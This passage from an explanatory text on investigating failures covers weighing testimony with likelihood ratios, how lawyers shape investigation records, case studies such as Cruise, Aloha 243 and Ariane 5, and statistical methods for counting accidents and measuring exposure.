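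Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson (2024), in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. In its January 2024 report, according to IoT World Today, the firm described Cruise's leaders as fixated on correcting false news stories that blamed their car for the accident instead of the other driver's Nissan. The firm wrote that this led them to give the media and the public selective information. But it also wrote that the evidence reviewed to date did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intentionally tried to mislead regulators.

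The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noticed that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, and almost nothing about what the two companies said to each other. It is addressed to the boards of Cruise and two GM holding companies. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Cruise (2024) said it would attach the report to a motion to approve a settlement. The report's intended readers therefore included the company's owners and a regulator considering a penalty, though none of this makes the findings false.

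In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000. Its deferred prosecution agreement lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024). Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms. NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving out details of the crash, the radio station KSFO reported.

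The law firm's January finding that the evidence "does not establish" intent to mislead does not strictly contradict the later admission. The finding described the evidence at that date, and an admission made to settle a criminal case is partly a bargain. But a reader who shortened the finding to "Cruise did not mean to mislead anyone" would have had to retract that claim within the year.

### Weighing a statement

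The likelihood ratio, which helped to separate the rotor from the rudder, also works for testimony. A reader multiplies the odds held before hearing a statement by its ratio:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × P(said if true) / P(said if false)

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company's staff did or did not follow a safety procedure, and the company says they did. The company would almost certainly say this if it were true, perhaps with probability 0.9, but might well say it even if it were false, perhaps with probability 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) The reader should therefore multiply the even starting odds by 0.9/0.6, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The company's statement has raised the probability only from 50 to 60 percent.

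Now suppose the company says that its staff skipped the procedure. Companies often keep quiet about such things, so the probability that it would say this if it were true may be only 0.4. But a company would very rarely invent a damaging fact about itself, so the probability that it would say this if it were false may be 0.02. The ratio is 20, which raises the probability that staff skipped the procedure to about 95 percent. The admission is strong evidence because false admissions are rare, even though true ones are not common either.

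A calculated admission is weaker evidence. A company might confess to a skipped procedure to keep investigators away from a decision by its directors, to close a case cheaply, or to look candid, like the managers in Salancik and Meindl's study. If such motives raise the probability of a false admission from 0.02 to 0.2, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2, and the probability that the admission is true falls from 95 percent to 67 percent. Before giving an admission full weight, a reader should find out what the company got in return for it and whether outsiders already had the proof. An admission is safer to rely on when others can test it, which is why Boeing's discovery that the rudder valve could reverse was such strong evidence.

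The rule applies to individual statements, and one source can give both strong and weak evidence in the same paragraph. Cruise's statement that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging is strong evidence because it damages the company and documents could have exposed it if it were false. Its statement that staff expected officials to ask questions is weaker because Cruise would probably have said so whether or not it was true.

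Readers can easily count one statement several times. If four employees independently gave the self-excusing account above, a reader could multiply four factors of 1.5 and reach a probability of about 84 percent. If the four had prepared together with the company's lawyer, the last three accounts would add almost no evidence, and the probability would stay near 60 percent.

A report's omission of an event also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose a company would omit a second impact from its report half the time if one had happened, and would never report one that hadn't. If a second impact was as likely as not beforehand, its omission lowers the probability only to 33 percent, though many readers would take the omission as proof that there was none.

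### How lawyers affect what people write down

Some evidence is never recorded because writing it down would be risky. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer if they were made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. These protections give a company a reason to let its lawyers run the technical investigation after a failure.

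Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied how legal privilege affects data breach investigations in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), using more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers sometimes tell investigators not to recommend security improvements, limit their direct contact with the client, and restrict who at the company may see the findings. Increasingly, lawyers also tell investigators not to write a final report. These practices protect the company in court but make it harder for its own engineers to learn what went wrong.

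A ruling against the bank Capital One shows why the lawyers are worried. In 2019 the bank disclosed that a hacker had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and customers who were suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. The bank had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work before the breach, and it later gave the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court held that the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

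This helped the customers, but it also gave other companies a reason to write less down and share it with fewer people. Someone reconstructing a failure should therefore ask whether investigators produced a written report, who instructed them, and whether an oral briefing replaced it. A missing report is weak evidence that the investigators found nothing. Lawsuits can also make records public, as they did in the Therac-25 case.

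### Other interested witnesses

Victims usually know what they felt and when, but seldom why it happened. Leveson and Turner report that the patient in Marietta told the technician "You burned me" right after her treatment, and that the technician replied that this was impossible. She was right, and she had no lawsuit at stake when she said it. Victims' later claims about what a company knew deserve the same scrutiny as the company's denials, because by then the victims may have talked to lawyers and reporters and read about other cases.

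A plaintiff gains by showing that the harm was large and that the defendant had early warning of it. The plaintiff's lawyers can force a company to produce documents that journalists could not get, but they choose which ones to quote in a complaint. A complaint is therefore useful for learning what documents exist, but not for judging what is typical of them. If the case settles, the documents the lawyers did not quote may stay sealed.

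Whistleblowers often have direct knowledge and may lose their careers by speaking, which discourages false accusations. They may also have a grievance or their own involvement to hide. Some also have money at stake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays eligible whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Dean, an insider who turned on his employer, made the kind of errors to expect from a whistleblower. He was right about the wrongdoing but overstated how clearly he had warned of trouble.

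Official committees may have no stake in a particular answer, but they have to turn a complicated series of events into a report people can understand. *Learning from Disasters* (van der Voort and de Bruijn, 2009) shows how much the way they do this matters. Eleven people died in a fire at a detention centre at Schiphol airport in 2005, and the Dutch Safety Board concluded that fewer would have died if the organisations responsible had paid more attention to fire safety. A year later, officials in Amsterdam breached regulations by letting a ship take toxic waste back on board, and the waste ended up near the Ivorian coast, where ten people died. The Hulshof Commission concluded that the officials' procedures had probably been good enough for ordinary days, and said it could not have determined who was to blame.

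Both inquiries found broken rules and poor cooperation. The Safety Board asked which decisions had led to the deaths, while the Hulshof Commission asked what had made the decisions understandable and compared them with the same officials' ordinary work. The choice of approach can change how an inquiry judges a single component. The fire alarm at Schiphol had a built-in delay, which held up the firefighters that night but would have prevented many false alarms on other nights. A committee that examines only the fire will call the delay a defect. Van der Voort and de Bruijn make a similar complaint about the inquiry into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. They say it treated managers' refusals to request images of the damaged wing as missed opportunities, but said too little about the trade-offs the managers faced or the many requests they had denied without a disaster.

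### Which records to trust first

When first-hand sources disagree, a sensible default is to prefer the one higher on this list. A record made before anyone knew how things would turn out comes first because nobody could have shaped it to fit the outcome. A strong admission against interest can justify an exception.

1. **Automatic recordings and logs from before and during the failure.** Check what the system did not store, and who has had access to the files since.
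2. **Messages, notes and test results that people wrote before they knew the outcome.** Find out who selected them and ask for the ones around them.
3. **Statements from the first hours, before the witness talked to colleagues, lawyers or reporters.** Give more weight to what the witness saw, felt or did than to explanations.
4. **Early reports to regulators, insurers and customers.** Put the versions side by side and look for facts that only some recipients got.
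5. **Interviews and testimony from months later.** Rely on them for repeated events and the general state of affairs, and check dates, exact words and the witness's own warnings against older records.
6. **Post-mortems and reports by hired law firms.** Find out who paid, who could still face a lawsuit, and whose messages the report never quotes.
7. **Memoirs and anniversary interviews.** Use them mainly to find out which older records to ask for.

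## Judging how much one or a few cases can prove

A reconstruction covers only one failure, however trustworthy its records, but it can still settle some general questions. One overdose was enough to refute AECL's claim that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, whether or not the Tyler machine was typical.

A single failure can also expose a mistaken assumption behind a whole design. On April 28, 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed with passengers strapped into their seats in the open air.

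Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Metal straps divided the skin into panels about 10 inches square, so that a tear would stop at the straps and one panel would flap open, releasing the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing's engineers expected the largest holes to come from broken engine blades, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the holes stayed under 40 inches. They also pressurised and depressurised part of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its planned life, and found no major cracks.

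But that test section was new, properly bonded and dry. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, made short flights in salty air, and had flaws in its bonding that let salt water between the metal sheets. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets and suddenly joined into a single crack that the straps could not stop.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technical assumption that people had good reason to believe but that turned out to be false. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident, in which several trivial faults combine in a way nobody could have predicted. The same combination will probably never recur, and engineers learn little from it about the parts involved. An epistemic accident is likely to recur in other machines of the same design until somebody corrects the mistaken belief. If Downer is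 right, a single case is most valuable when it contradicts something the designers believed.

The torn fuselage proved that the assumption about cracks was false, but it is harder to establish whether the assumption had been reasonable. The NTSB faulted the airline's maintenance, while Aloha protested that it had met the regulator's requirements. The industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracks in the skin. Downer says that he uses the accident as an illustration more than as evidence, and that his category would hold even if the accident did not belong in it. He also expects that companies could use the idea to deny blame. A company that does so should be able to produce documents from before the accident that show why its engineers believed what they did.

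### Four tests for an explanation

Social scientists call testing explanations against detailed evidence from inside a single case process tracing, much as the NTSB did with the 737s. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test by how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. We can write each test as a pair of likelihood ratios. The first applies if the investigator finds the evidence, and the second if the investigator looks for it and it isn't there. The probabilities in this table are invented.

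| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

Suppose an investigator suspects that a software update caused an outage, and starts with even odds. If the update did cause it, the logs should show that it reached the servers first. This is a hoop test, because the hypothesis has to get through it to survive. But companies install updates all the time, so there is a 50 percent chance of finding a recent one even if something else caused the outage. Passing the test therefore raises the probability only from 50 to 66 percent, while failing it lowers the probability to 9 percent. (It doesn't fall to zero because the logs may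 be wrong.)

In this example, a smoking gun would be a crash record that names the new code. Most crashes caused by the code leave no such record, but one would hardly ever appear if the code were not at fault. Finding one raises the probability that the code was at fault to 95 percent. Failing to find one lowers it only to 45 percent, so a company's announcement that investigators "found no evidence" of this kind is only weak evidence that the code was not at fault.

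Weak tests can add up. Three independent hoop tests like the one above have a combined ratio of about 6.9, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 87 percent. But three servers that received the update together count as one test, because their results are not independent.

### Where the numbers come from

Investigators can sometimes get these probabilities from trials. Boeing's experiments with metal chips, for instance, gave some idea of how often a chip that jammed the rudder valve would leave a mark. More often investigators have to estimate the probabilities from experience, and critics have good reasons to distrust these estimates. Two competent people may choose different numbers. An investigator has also usually seen the evidence before choosing, and may pick numbers that lead to the conclusion they favour.

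It is also hard to estimate how probable the evidence would be under explanations nobody has thought of. An estimate based on the chip tests would have put the chance of an unmarked jam close to zero, which was wrong for a jam caused by temperature.

The result is most sensitive to errors in the smallest probabilities. If the chance of a false smoking gun in the table were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the ratio would drop from 20 to 4, and the probability of the hypothesis from 95 to 80 percent. Few people can reliably tell a one percent chance from a five percent chance by intuition, so an investigator should try a range of values and report whether the conclusion changes.

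An investigator who writes that the evidence "strongly suggests" an update caused an outage has made the same judgments as one who calculates a probability, but hasn't shown them. Putting numbers on those judgments helps to find the one on which the conclusion depends. The numbers are less useful for expressing the conclusion, and it would be silly to report a 95.2 percent probability that the update caused the outage.

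### Ariane 5: agreed facts and different lessons

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The heads of the European and French space agencies appointed an independent board, the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board. Within seven weeks, its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), had traced the loss to one number that was too large.

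The rocket had two identical units that measured its position and movement, one active and one as a backup. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes this had allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, and engineers had used it once, in 1989. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. This shut down the backup unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, the active one. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

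The evidence for this account is unusually good. The program code was consistent with it, so the account passed a hoop test. Engineers also ran the unit's software with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. After search teams recovered both units, the board could read the circumstances of the failure from their memories. This came close to a doubly decisive test, since a unit should have stored a record of this failure only if it had stopped for this reason. The board could not fully explain why the hydraulic pressure in the main engine's steering had begun to fluctuate 22 seconds into the sequence, but judged the fluctuation irrelevant.

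The board considered the technical causes established "beyond reasonable doubt", but any one of several changes would have saved the rocket. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They could have protected the other three, switched off the alignment routine at lift-off, or let the units keep sending their best estimates after an error. The companies involved had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

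The board made 14 recommendations, which covered all these points and others. It also criticised the thinking behind the design, which had prepared for random hardware faults. A backup is a sensible remedy for those, but when the fault is in the software, a backup running the same software will fail for the same reason.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, drew a narrower lesson. They blamed the reuse of software whose limits nobody had stated in the code, rather than management, the programming language, design, implementation or testing. Their remedy, design by contract, requires programmers to write down the conditions that each piece of software needs to work, in a form that tools can check. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash. Meyer worked for EiffelSoft, the company behind Eiffel, a programming language with this feature built in. In the web version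 of the article, *Put it in the contract* (1997), Jézéquel and Meyer warned more bluntly that reusing software without "Eiffel-like assertions" invited disaster.

Garlington (1997) replied to the web version in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He had worked on flight control software for military aircraft and was employed by Lockheed Martin. He argued that a contract would have saved the rocket only if a programmer had written the right condition, even though the team thought the error improbable. A qualified reviewer would then have had to read the condition and compare it with the trajectory, which was missing from the specification. Even the sample condition in the web article would not have worked, because it checked a number that was already an integer, and the software had failed while converting the number to an integer. The printed version does not have this mistake. Garlington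 thought that a realistic test of the whole system would have exposed the fault without any change to the code.

The evidence favours Garlington on this last point, because engineers ran a similar simulation after the crash and the failure appeared, while the claim about contracts depends on a guess about what reviewers would have noticed. But Garlington's remedy also depends on people deciding to run the test. In 1992 the project dropped its original plan to include the real units in its system simulations, for reasons that the board called technically valid.

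Jézéquel later accepted that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the crash, and said the article had only tried to interest readers in the idea. The web page that carries his reply also has comments by Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language used in the failed software. Dewar thought almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash, and complained that enthusiasts for a programming language often claim it would have prevented some famous disaster. His complaint included people who had said Ada would have prevented the failure of the baggage system at Denver's airport.

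People often drew the lesson that matched their own profession. In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) collected readings of the board's report in which programmers blamed the programming, designers the design, requirements engineers the requirements, testers the testing and project managers the management. He considered all these readings valid and added poor risk management. He thought the engineers' decision to leave the variable unprotected was right until the requirements changed. A colleague pointed out that these were the views of researchers, and that practitioners were much less eager to accept the blame. Researchers also have an interest in such explanations, since a disaster caused by bad testing makes research on testing look important.

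In a 1998 analysis published by the University of Bielefeld, Peter Ladkin traced the error to the requirements. He found Garlington's criticism broadly correct but still thought the programming language was partly to blame. He also noted that an accident usually has many causes without which it would not have happened.

People can agree about what caused the Ariane 5 failure and still disagree about its lesson. Whether a change would have saved the rocket is a question about one flight, but whether to recommend that change to other engineers depends on how many future failures it would prevent, what it would cost and what new faults it might introduce. Investigators can't determine those things from the memory of a recovered guidance unit, so anyone who cites Ariane 5 in favour of a method should also have evidence from other projects.

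### The dispute over small samples

In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), King, Keohane and Verba argued that qualitative and quantitative research should follow the same logic. On that basis, they objected to small samples and to selecting cases by their outcome, such as studying only failures. They also warned that a single observation may reflect chance or a bad measurement. They advised researchers to look for more observations, including within the same case, and to say how uncertain their conclusions are.

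Their critics answered that evidence from inside a case works differently from an additional case. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz compared it to a murder investigation, in which one piece of evidence can show who did it. The Ariane 5 investigation supports this argument. Data from twenty other rocket failures would add almost nothing to what the guidance units' memory revealed about why the units stopped. Bad measurements are a legitimate worry, but the board addressed it by drawing on two recovered units, the code and a simulation.

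The small-sample objection is much stronger against the lessons drawn from a case. Investigators cannot learn from one crash whether contracts or full system tests prevent more failures, however carefully they study it. For that question, each project is a single observation, and twenty more projects would help a great deal.

The warning about selection also applies only to some claims. If someone says that a certain kind of failure happens only in badly documented projects, one such failure in a well-documented project refutes the claim, even if the investigator has studied only failures. But to show that reusing software makes failure more likely, the investigator has to study successes too. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected variable and did not fail in this way. The missing protection was therefore not enough to destroy a rocket without Ariane 5's new trajectory, and someone who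 had studied only the crash could easily have exaggerated the danger of reuse.

In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) defended single cases more ambitiously. He set out to correct the beliefs that general knowledge is worth more than knowledge of particular cases, that nobody can generalise from one case, that cases are useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, that they tend to confirm what the researcher already thought, and that they are hard to summarise.

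Flyvbjerg's best argument is against the second belief. Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster. After the invention of the air pump, anyone could watch a feather and a piece of lead fall at the same speed in a vacuum. If the rule failed for such different materials, it would presumably fail for the rest, so nobody needed a random sample of objects. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. His social example is a study by John Goldthorpe and his colleagues, who wanted to test the idea that well-paid workers were losing their sense of class. They chose Luton, a prosperous English industrial town where the idea was most likely to hold. They found a working-class culture there anyway, which made the idea doubtful for places where conditions favoured it less.

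This argument works if the researcher knows beforehand which case is extreme. That is a fairly safe assumption for lead and feathers, but less so for towns or companies, which differ in many ways. Accident investigators also can't choose where accidents happen, though they may notice when one happens in an unlikely place. Ariane 5 could be such a case, because the board praised the programme's engineering and documentation. If the praise was deserved, the crash refutes the belief that good documentation is enough to prevent this kind of error. But the two agencies responsible for the programme had appointed the board, which also found that the project's reviews had missed the software's limits.

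Flyvbjerg's case against the first belief is weaker. He concludes that predictive theories and universals "cannot be found in the study of human affairs", which is itself a universal claim about human affairs. He also points out that experts rely on close knowledge of several thousand cases. This is a good reason to study cases, and it supports the kind of teaching Peck did, but it gives little reason to trust a single case.

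### Near misses and imagined alternatives

An organisation that has had one disaster can't wait for more before learning from it. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested interpreting a single event in more detail and from more points of view, and also learning from events that nearly happened or could have happened.

Near misses add evidence, whereas more points of view on the same case, as in Nuseibeh's collection, add only hypotheses. The fuses that students kept blowing on the Therac-20 revealed the fault that killed patients on the Therac-25, and the Eastwind crew survived to describe how their pedals felt. March, Sproull and Tamuz noted that a near miss is ambiguous, because a pilot who avoids a collision shows both that the danger is real and that pilots can escape it. Asking what prevented the harm helps in interpreting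 a near miss. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked as designed, so the blown fuses were evidence of both a software fault and a working barrier. If luck alone had protected the patients, the hospital should have treated the event almost like an accident.

A technology's record may also contain no near misses. On Ariane 4, the variable that later caused Ariane 5's failure stayed safely below its limit, so engineers searching the flight records would probably have seen nothing alarming. They would have learned more by imagining the same software on Ariane 5's trajectory.

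A claim about what would have happened under different conditions is only as reliable as whatever determines the imagined outcome. In the simulation after the Ariane crash, the real software determined the outcome, so the result is strong evidence. When Jézéquel and Meyer imagined a review team that would have spotted a violated contract, the outcome depended on their opinion of review teams. The simulator flights after the Air Florida crash fall in between, because a machine calculated the aircraft's response but the pilots probably expected the stall.

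## Turning many failures into counts and rates

To find out whether reused software makes rockets fail more often, a researcher has to count failures. The researcher defines what counts as a failure, gathers reports, codes the causes (assigns each failure to categories) and checks that a second coder agrees. The researcher then finds the exposure, the number of times the failure could have happened, and compares the failures with cases that did not fail.

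### Defining the event

The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* define an aircraft accident as an event that happens between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, and that involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. This definition includes a flight on which turbulence breaks a passenger's leg but excludes two airliners missing each other by 50 feet. The NTSB includes suicide, sabotage and other intentional acts in its accident counts but leaves them out of its rates, so dividing the count by the flight hours may not give the published rate.

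Near-collisions need their own definition. One kind the FAA counts is the runway incursion. *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* (Healey, Debban and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway.

A small count can change depending on whether it covers a calendar year or a fiscal year. Broderick's *U.S. Runway Safety Improved In 2024, FAA Data Shows* reports that the FAA classified seven incursions in calendar 2024 in its two most serious categories. Ryan's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* gives nine for fiscal 2024, which began three months earlier. Comparing the calendar-year count with the count for a later fiscal year will exaggerate any increase.

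### Estimating the failures nobody reported

Every list of failures misses some, but two lists that overlap can give an idea of how many. Suppose one list has 120 reports, another has 90, and 30 events appear on both. The first list caught 30 of the 90 events on the second, or a third of them. If it also caught a third of all events, there must have been about 360:

estimated total = (reports on first list × reports on second list) / reports on both = (120 × 90) / 30 = 360

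The two lists together contain 180 different events, so the estimate implies that another 180 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a second catch.

The method assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second. Lists compiled from the same news sources break this assumption. Suppose there were 360 events, but both compilers read the same newspapers and 60 events appear on both lists. The estimate drops to 180, half the true number. Fatal accidents also tend to lower the estimate, even when the compilers work separately, because they tend to get onto every list.

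Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the compilers describe the same event so differently that nobody recognises the match, the overlap looks smaller than it is. Missing 10 of the 30 matches would raise the estimate from 360 to 540. Even if every assumption holds, chance leaves a range of roughly 270 to 450 in this example. An estimate from news-based lists is best read as a minimum, if somebody has checked the matches carefully.

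### Coding the causes

*Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* (Aloisio and Marais, 2020) codes the causes of 30 accidents and 33 failed or troubled projects. The accidents included Aloha Flight 243 and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig fire, and the projects included Denver's airport baggage system and the F-35 fighter. Aloisio and Marais took 966 findings from reports on these failures. They reworded each finding to say who did what, removed the details specific to its case, and ended up with 23 causes. They then calculated the share of failures in which each cause appeared at least once.

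The rewording makes different failures comparable, but it discards a lot of detail. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew got a worrying result from a pressure test and ran another test instead of finding out why. On the F-35, managers relied on computer simulations that missed design problems. The rewording describes both as "subjected to inadequate testing", although a rule that would have helped the rig's crew might not have helped the F-35.

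Coding also requires judgment, so a second person should repeat some of it. An associate recoded seven of the projects and agreed with the original coding 82 percent of the time on average, with a range from 70 to 96 percent. Aloisio and Marais call this very good agreement. But coders will often agree by luck if most of the answers are "no". Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

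κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether poor training contributed to each failure. Each coder says yes to 30 reports. They both say yes to 21 and both say no to 61, so they agree on 82. If each had chosen 30 reports at random, they would be expected to agree on yes 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and on no 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), a total of 58 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

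Now suppose each coder says yes to only 10 reports and they still agree on 82. Chance alone would also produce 82 percent agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.

Aloisio and Marais do not give a kappa, but their table of causes allows a rough guess. The average cause appeared in about 30 percent of the projects. If both coders used the codes about that often, 82 percent agreement would again give a kappa of about 0.57, usually described as moderate. That is good enough to tell a very common cause from a rare one, but not to rank causes whose frequencies differ by a few percentage points. Kappa also measures only consistency, so two coders misled by the same report can still agree perfectly.

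### Where the coded causes come from

A coder can count only the causes that an investigator wrote down, so every count of causes depends on where the investigators stopped looking. Aloisio and Marais found a failure to train people in 63 percent of the accidents but only 12 percent of the projects. They think some differences of this kind probably arose because accident investigations are more thorough. Their findings on the Deepwater Horizon accident came from two official reports, while those on the F-35 project came from four newspaper articles and a Defense Department report. If a reporter never asked about training, a project with poor training would be coded the same way as one with excellent training.

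Counts of runway incursions by cause have the same problem. Ryan reports that the US Department of Transportation's inspector general attributed nearly 62 percent of the 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024 to pilot deviations. But Healey and colleagues note that an earlier study linked incursions to nonstandard taxiway layouts. A pilot who takes a wrong turn at a confusing junction would presumably count as a pilot deviation, though an investigator who looked further might have blamed the junction. In a January 2026 NTSB statement, the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, quoted research that calls human error "the last event in the causal chain" before a crash, and described it as a consequence of deeper failures.

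In May 2026 the NTSB added causal and contributing factors to its public accident dashboard, so anyone can now count them. Some accidents have many. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued 75 findings on the collision (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). A table that allowed only one cause per accident would omit almost all of these findings.

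### Finding the exposure

The number of accidents can fall while the risk per hour flown rises. For general aviation, which is mostly private flying, the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 226 fatal accidents in fiscal 2018 and 211 in fiscal 2020. But people flew fewer hours in 2020, so the rate rose from 0.89 to 0.91 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours.

The unit of exposure should be the occasion on which the failure can happen. US airlines had 0.159 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2014, or 0.311 per 100,000 departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Either rate can be used to track the same airlines from year to year, but the choice can determine which of two airlines looks safer. Suppose two airlines each have one accident per million departures, but one operates one-hour flights and the other eight-hour flights. The long-haul airline looks eight times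 safer per flight hour, although passengers face the same risk per flight on both. Departures are the fairer measure for accidents during take-off and landing.

The exposure figure may be an estimate. For general aviation, the NTSB's *Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents for Calendar Year 2019* lists an FAA survey of flying activity among its sources. *Overall Accident Data*, from the aircraft owners and pilots association AOPA, reports that general aviation logged 28.4 million hours in 2023, over 1.6 million more than the year before, and that the increase helped lower the accident rate. If a survey overstates flying hours by 5 percent, the accident rate will be about 5 percent too low.

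### Comparing failures with successes

Suppose engineers examine 100 failed machines and find the same component in 80 of them. It looks guilty. But they have selected on the outcome, and they need to know how many of the 900 machines that worked had the component too. This table uses invented numbers and gives three possible answers:

| Working machines with the component, out of 900 | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
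|---|---|---|
| 720 | 80 of 800, or 10% | 20 of 200, or 10% |
| 360 | 80 of 440, or 18% | 20 of 560, or 4% |
| 855 | 80 of 935, or 9% | 20 of 65, or 31% |

In every row, 80 of the 100 failed machines have the component. With 720, the component is common but makes no difference. With 360, machines that have it fail about five times as often as those that don't, and with 855 it may even protect them.

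The engineers can inspect a random sample of the 900 working machines to estimate how common the component is among them. A difference in rates would not prove that the component causes failures, since it might be more common in older machines that fail for other reasons.

Aloisio and Marais included no successful projects. They found a failure to supervise in 76 percent of the troubled projects and advise organisations to look first for the most frequent causes. This may be sensible advice, but if poor supervision is just as common in successful projects, fixing it might not prevent many failures.

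Studying only survivors causes the opposite mistake. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Jerker Denrell (2003) argued that risky practices look better than they are because failed firms tend to disappear from view. Suppose 100 firms adopt a bold strategy and 100 a cautious one. Half the bold firms earn 20 percent and half lose 20 percent, so their average return is zero. The cautious firms all earn 5 percent. If the firms that lost money close, a researcher who arrives later will find returns of 20 percent among the bold firms and 5 percent among the cautious ones, and may recommend the worse strategy. An engineer who surveys only the pumps still running after ten years can make the same mistake, because the pumps that failed have been scrapped.

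### Is flying getting less safe?

In *The New York Times Magazine* on November 12, 2026, James Fallows, a journalist and private pilot, wrote that US air travel was still "phenomenally safe" by every statistical measure, but that the foundations of its record "may be cracking". He wrote that the rate of accidents and close calls over the previous 22 months suggested a system under enormous strain.

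The NTSB publicly rebuked the magazine the same day. Daleo, in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*, reports that the agency said it had told the magazine "aviation remains incredibly safe". The agency accused the article of distorting its answers "in a clear attempt to malign the President and his Administration". It also disputed some details, including the origin of a rule on pilots' flying hours, which came from Congress. The NTSB had its own interest, since the government funds it, and its statement thanked the administration for its resources.

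Daleo collected the official figures:

| Year | Civil aviation accidents | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Deaths | Runway incursions per million take-offs and landings | Most serious incursions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,507 | 6.6 | 477 | – | – |
| 2020 | 1,141 | 5.6 | 346 | 28 | 16 |
| 2021 | 1,220 | 5.2 | 374 | 33 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,280 | 5.4 | 356 | 32 | 18 |
| 2023 | 1,214 | 4.6 | 325 | 33 | 22 |
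| 2024 | 1,201 | 4.5 | 321 | 30 | 7 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 30 | 14 |
| 2026 so far | – | – | – | 26 | 10 |

Between 2020 and 2024 the number of accidents rose by 5 percent, but the rate fell by 20 percent because people flew more. This appears to support the NTSB. However, the rates end in 2024, just before the 22 months Fallows was writing about. A separate NTSB dashboard, which Daleo used without its "other foreign" category, lists 1,176 accidents for 2024, 1,156 for 2025 and 993 for 2026 up to the day of the article, but gives no rates. So the NTSB's figures don't show a rise in accidents after 2024, but they don't yet include the rate Fallows mentioned.

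The accident figures also mostly reflect general aviation, which had 1,097 accidents in 2023, about 90 percent of the total. None of the 321 deaths in 2024 involved a scheduled airline, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. An airline passenger's risk could double without visibly changing the overall rate.

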